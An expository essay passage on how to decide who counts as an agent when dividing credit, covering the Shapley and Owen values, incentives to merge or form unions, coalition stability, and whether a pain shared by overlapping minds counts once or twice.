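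*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) disputes that the choice is so open. It argues that predicting behavior isn't the same as explaining what causes it, and that verdicts based on prediction can vary with how much agency the observer assumes. Suppose two airlines always raise their fares on the same day. Treating them as one agent might predict their fares very well, whether they are conspiring or both responding to the price of fuel. Which explanation is right doesn't depend on what an investigator finds convenient. The investigator could find out by looking for messages between the airlines, or by checking whether one still follows when the other changes its fares for some unrelated reason.

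The objection shows that some lists are worse than others, even for a given purpose, because they count a coincidence as a joint decision. More than one list may still be right. Partners in a marriage and managers in a firm do influence each other, but to different degrees and about different things, so someone still has to decide how much influence makes a group one agent.

Even if agency depends on the frame, some frames can be better than others. In physics, an object's speed depends on the observer's frame of reference, but exact rules convert one observer's measurements into another's. Abel and colleagues don't offer such rules for agency. They give a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible standard. Jørgensen and colleagues take a step toward such rules by defining abstractions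 that show when a description of a group fits a description of its members. But both descriptions remain valid, so a designer still has to choose between them.

Choosing by purpose brings back part of the original problem, because people can argue about the purpose. If farm payments are meant to support farms, Bob and Sue's land is one farm and should perhaps have one limit, but if they are meant to support farmers, there should be two limits. Bob and Sue would gain from the second interpretation. Purpose also seems the wrong guide for some kinds of credit. If copies of a program could suffer, the number suffering wouldn't depend on what an observer wanted to predict.

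When several lists of agents would serve a purpose equally well, a designer has a reason to choose the one that makes it hardest to change one's status. People can found a company for a small fee, open a second account for free and rewrite a contract whenever they like, but they can't easily become two people. This favors counting people wherever credit is valuable, even if a firm or a couple would pass several tests for being one agent. The same reasoning doesn't help with programs, which have no equivalent of a birth certificate. For them, a designer might do better to count something that is hard to multiply, such as the computers they run on or the people responsible for them.

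## Should a group be listed alongside its members?

A list of people leaves out firms and couples, even those that pass several tests for being an agent. A designer who thinks both a firm and its partners are agents might list them all and give each the same credit. This brings back the incentive to merge.

Suppose each entry earns one unit. Ann, Bob and Carol have three entries as individuals. If every group also earns a unit, they can register a firm for each of the three pairs and another for all three people, which brings the total to seven entries. In general, each of $n$ people can be in or out of a group, so there are $2^n-1$ possible entries, excluding the empty group. Ten people could have 1,023 entries, and twenty could have more than a million.

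If a set of $s$ people joins a separate set of $t$ people, the number of places they gain is

$$(2^{s+t}-1)-(2^s-1)-(2^t-1)=(2^s-1)(2^t-1).$$

This is always positive, because any group from one side can now combine with any group from the other. In the earlier example of six people sharing 720 dollars, three of them could register every possible group among themselves. They would then hold seven of the ten places on the list and get 504 dollars instead of 360. If the other three did the same, everyone would be back at 120 dollars, with fourteen places on the list instead of six.

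Stricter limits on groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. If groups can only be separate or nested, like teams within departments within a firm, $n$ people can fill at most $2n-1$ places. But two people who start a firm still get three units instead of two. To remove the incentive, the designer would have to deduct the firm's unit from its partners' credit, so that listing the firm changes only who holds the money.

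The Shapley value gives no credit just for being listed, so a firm that adds nothing to any group it joins gets nothing. Double counting can still occur if the firm is credited with a power that belongs to its members. Suppose a project needs A1, A2 and B, and the two As set up a firm whose signature the project also needs. The credit is now split equally among four required entries, three of which the As control, so their share rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Because the As decide whether the firm signs, this counts their consent twice.

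### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen proposed a compromise in 1977. Each player belongs to exactly one group, called a *union*, and a union can consist of a single player. The rule first divides the total among the unions, treating each as a single player, and then divides each union's share among its members. Both the union and its members receive credit, but the members' credit comes out of the union's.

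The *Owen value*, as defined by Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, averages an agent's marginal contributions over the orders in which the members of each union arrive one right after another. If $P$ is the division into unions and $\Pi_P$ is the set of these orders,

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i(v,P)=\frac{1}{|\Pi_P|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_P}\bigl[v(B_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(B_i^\pi)\bigr],$$

where $B_i^\pi$ contains everyone who arrives before $i$ in the order $\pi$. If everyone is in a separate union, or everyone is in the same one, all orders count and the result is the Shapley value.

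Suppose A1 and A2 form a union and B stays alone. The project needs all three, so in each order of arrival, whoever arrives last gets all the credit.

| Order of arrival | Who gets the credit | Counts when the As are in a union? |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | B | Yes |
| A2, A1, B | B | Yes |
| B, A1, A2 | A2 | Yes |
| B, A2, A1 | A1 | Yes |
| A1, B, A2 | A2 | No |
| A2, B, A1 | A1 | No |

Without the union, each of the three agents arrives last in two of the six orders and gets 1/3. The union rules out the two orders in which B arrives between the As. An A is last in both of those, so B is last in two of the four remaining orders and gets 1/2. The union gets the other 1/2, which is 1/4 for each member.

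Under the Owen value, the members of any union, including the two As, together get exactly what they would get if they merged into one agent. The rule prevents double counting but leaves the incentive to merge or split as it was under the Shapley value. Here it produces the same loss as in the joint-bargaining paradox.

According to *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015), the Owen value is the only value with five properties. It divides the whole total among the agents, gives nothing to agents who never contribute, and gives each agent the same amount in two combined games as it would get from the two games separately. It also gives equal shares to interchangeable members of the same union and to interchangeable unions. The last property explains the As' loss. Their union and B are equally indispensable, so each gets half, even though the union has two members.

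### When forming a union pays

The three children buying ice cream do better in pairs. Their Owen values, in grams, are as follows:

| Union | Charlie | Marcie | Pattie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or all three together | 250 | 375 | 375 |
| Marcie and Pattie | 125 | 437.5 | 437.5 |
| Charlie and Marcie | 312.5 | 437.5 | 250 |
| Charlie and Pattie | 312.5 | 250 | 437.5 |

Each member of any pair gains 62.5 grams, half of the 125 grams that a pair gains by merging. As with a merger, the partners gain because they bear less of the three children's negative Harsanyi dividend. In the project that needs A1, A2 and B, the dividend is positive, so the partners lose.

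Buyers who would otherwise compete have a similar reason to unite. *A Bargaining Game with Coalition Formation* (Montero Garcia, 1998) considers a seller with one item and two buyers who value it differently, say at 100 and 60 dollars. If everyone bargains separately and talks are unlikely to break down, the price is about 80 dollars, so the buyer who values it more gains about 20 dollars and the other gains nothing. If the buyers form a cartel, the price falls to about 50 dollars, leaving them about 50 dollars to share.

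The seller can also pay the weaker buyer to stay out of the cartel, or make a deal with the stronger buyer. In Montero Garcia's model, each of the three possible pairs forms with probability one third, no matter how little the weaker buyer would pay for the item.

### Which unions will people choose?

Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, consider players who choose their unions knowing that the Owen value will determine what each player gets. An arrangement of unions is *stable* if no group of players can regroup in a way that makes every member of that group better off. Whether they would be better off can depend on what the players they leave behind do next.

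Hart and Kurz model this by having each player name the union they want to join. *Stable Coalition Structures* (Abe, 2019) explains their two versions. In *model γ*, a union forms only if all its proposed members name it, so if one leaves, the others end up alone. In *model δ*, everyone who names the same union joins it, even if some of its proposed members don't, so the members who stay behind remain together.

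The two models give different results for the project that needs A1, A2 and B. If all three form a union, each gets 1/3. In model δ, the As stay together if B leaves, so B would get 1/2 and the union is unstable. In model γ, the As separate if B leaves, so B would still get only 1/3 and the union is stable. A union of just the As is unstable in both models, because either of them can raise their share from 1/4 to 1/3 by leaving.

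In the ice cream example, any pair is stable in both models. If Marcie and Pattie are in a union, Charlie would like to replace one of them, but neither would get more with him than she already has. To win one over, he would have to offer her some of his own ice cream, which the model doesn't allow.

Hart and Kurz also define two tests in which groups are more cautious, leaving only if they can make all their members better off however outsiders regroup. Under *α-stability*, a group needs a single plan that works against every regrouping. Under *β-stability*, it can use a different plan for each. Any arrangement that is stable in model γ or δ passes both tests.

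*Stable Coalition Structures* (Hart and Kurz, 1984) applies the theory to voting and other games. *Hedonic Games with Externalities* (Abe, 2016) reports Hart and Kurz's results for five equal voters who decide by majority. The stable arrangements under all four tests are those with a union of exactly three voters, whether or not the other two also unite. Each of the three gets 1/3 of the power. Adding a fourth member would reduce each share to 1/4 without helping them win.

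Acemoglu and colleagues' model, by contrast, predicts a ruling group of four, because two members of a group of three could expel the third. Hart and Kurz's players face less of this danger, because two voters who expelled a third would lose their majority and could no longer be sure of winning.

Abe also reports their results for an *apex game*, which has one large party and several small ones. The large party can win with any small one, and the small parties can win without the large one only if they all unite. With five or more parties, the only stable arrangement in model γ is a union of all the small parties. In model δ, no arrangement is stable.

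The Owen value shows why the two models differ. If the four small parties unite, each gets 1/4 of the power. If one of them then joins the large party and the other three stay together, the defector gets 1/2. If the other three separate, the large party has more potential partners and gets 3/4, leaving the defector with 1/4, the same as before.

The defector's gain in model δ doesn't last either. The large party gets 1/2 while the other three small parties are united. If the large party replaces the defector with one of those three, the small parties left outside are less united. The large party then gets 2/3 and its new partner gets 1/3, so both gain.

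The prediction also depends on how a union divides its credit. Abe gives each member an equal share, so a small party that joins the large one gets 1/2, whatever the others do. Under that rule, the union of small parties fails every stability test in Abe's paper.

Members of a group may only have to decide whether to stay in it. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga give the example of national parties in the European Parliament, which can vote with their European group or act alone. If only one group faces this choice and its members change their minds one at a time, each for their own benefit, they always reach a point where nobody wants to switch. If members of every group can choose, they may keep switching forever. There may be no stable arrangement in which no group dissolves completely, though one always exists if no group has more than two members.

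### Giving larger unions more weight

Vidal-Puga's rule avoids the loss from forming a union by giving larger unions a larger share. The union of A1 and A2 then gets 2/3, so each member still gets 1/3. All arrangements of the three agents are now stable, because nobody's share changes. The final version of Vidal-Puga's paper shows that the joint-bargaining paradox disappears in every convex game.

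The drawback was that someone could strengthen a union by adding a friend who contributes nothing. *A collective value* (Kamijo, 2005) also weights unions by size, but divides what a union gains by bargaining with others equally among its members. In the earlier example, where two workers could earn a dollar only together, a worker who brings in a friend still gets 67 cents for the pair, but keeps only 33 of it, compared with 50 when alone. The worker would invite the friend only if the friend handed back at least 17 cents. They could still agree on such a payment, because together they gain 17 cents.

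### When minds overlap

Philosophers face a similar double-counting problem when they ask how much welfare there is. People usually assume that only one subject feels each pain, but future technology might connect two brains so closely that two subjects feel a single pain. It isn't obvious whether that pain should count once or twice.

There may already be real cases of two people sharing one experience. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins who are joined at the head, and sensory information seems to pass between their brains. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana has tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. They may share a single taste experience, or Krista's experience may cause a separate but similar one in Tatiana, in which case there are two experiences to count and no puzzle.

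One approach is to count *subjects*, so that a shared pain counts once for each being that feels it. Another is to count *states*, so that it counts only once. Suppose a blow to the hand causes a sensation that is bad to degree 2 and further distress that is bad to degree 8. The two approaches give these totals:

| Who feels the pain | Counting subjects | Counting states |
|---|---|---|
| Two people who share nothing | 20 | 20 |
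| Two people who share only the sensation | 20 | 18 |
| Two subjects who share everything | 20 | 10 |
| A thousand subjects who share everything | 10,000 | 10 |

Counting subjects seems right when two friends are both in severe pain and share only the feeling in one hand. It would be unfair to give them less pain relief than two strangers in the same condition.

But counting subjects seems wrong when the overlap is nearly complete. A person would still be conscious if any one of their cells were missing, so some philosophers think the body with a given cell and the body without it are both subjects. If $k$ cells were dispensable in any combination, there would be $2^k$ overlapping subjects. A larger person would contain many more subjects than a smaller one, but hitting the larger person's hand surely isn't that much worse.

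### Ways to avoid counting a pain twice

Some views avoid the problem by denying that subjects can share experiences. If each person has an indivisible soul that can't interact directly with other souls, then no two people feel the very same pain. A principle of integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness, similarly implies that two minds that become connected enough to share an experience merge into one.

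Another option is to accept that connected brains could share experiences but deny that each person contains many subjects. One might say that only the whole brain is conscious, or only the whole body. But it is hard to explain why a part that could be conscious by itself isn't conscious when attached to the rest.

We can also count states and still treat the two friends as almost two separate victims. On this *holistic* view, how bad a sensation is depends largely on how it affects the rest of a person's mind. The taste of ketchup is neither good nor bad in itself, but it is part of a pleasant experience for Krista and an unpleasant one for Tatiana. Likewise, most of the harm from the hammer is the fear, distress and frustration that each friend feels separately.

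This is why counting states gives 18 for the two friends in the table, close to the 20 from counting subjects. On a stronger version of the view, the sensation isn't bad in itself, and both approaches would give 16. Neither version makes the thousand overlapping subjects count separately, because they have no unshared distress.

Some pains, however, seem bad in themselves, whatever else is going on in the mind. Defenders of holism can reply that people sometimes enjoy a painful challenge, and that someone with enough meditative training might feel even a severe pain without minding it. But this reply would be much weaker if neuroscientists found that unpleasantness comes from a separate system that the rest of the mind can't influence.

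The philosopher Javier-Castellanos objects that counting states gets the order of importance wrong, since pain matters only because it is bad for someone. Holists partly answer this by locating most of the harm in a whole mind. They add that two subjects who share everything also share whatever makes them matter as individuals, so it is reasonable to count them together.

Cases in between remain difficult. Surgeons have treated some patients by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and some philosophers think this leaves two subjects in one head. If so, the two would share or coordinate so much of their mental life that it is unclear under holism whether their suffering should count once, twice or some amount in between.

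### Credit and concern

A group could raise the same question if it had experiences of its own. An ant colony, for example, might conceivably be conscious as well as the ants in it. If the colony's feelings were made up entirely of the ants' feelings, a count of states would include them only once. Any further feelings would add to the count. These might differ from the ants' feelings, since the colony could be content while every ant in it was unhappy.

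An ordinary firm may be an agent without feeling anything, so it can belong on a list that assigns credit for contributions but not on a list of beings whose welfare matters. A newborn baby may contribute nothing to a project and get no credit under the Shapley value, but its pain still matters.

The rules for dividing credit are therefore a poor guide to how much each member's welfare matters. Forming a union can lower a member's credit from 1/3 to 1/4, but it doesn't make that member's pain matter less.

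But the incentive to create more subjects returns when people use welfare estimates to distribute something scarce. Suppose a hospital gave every subject an equal claim to pain relief, and patients could create new subjects that shared all their experiences. Patients could then multiply their claims without adding any suffering. Counting states instead of subjects would prevent this, but the hospital would have to find out which experiences the subjects shared.
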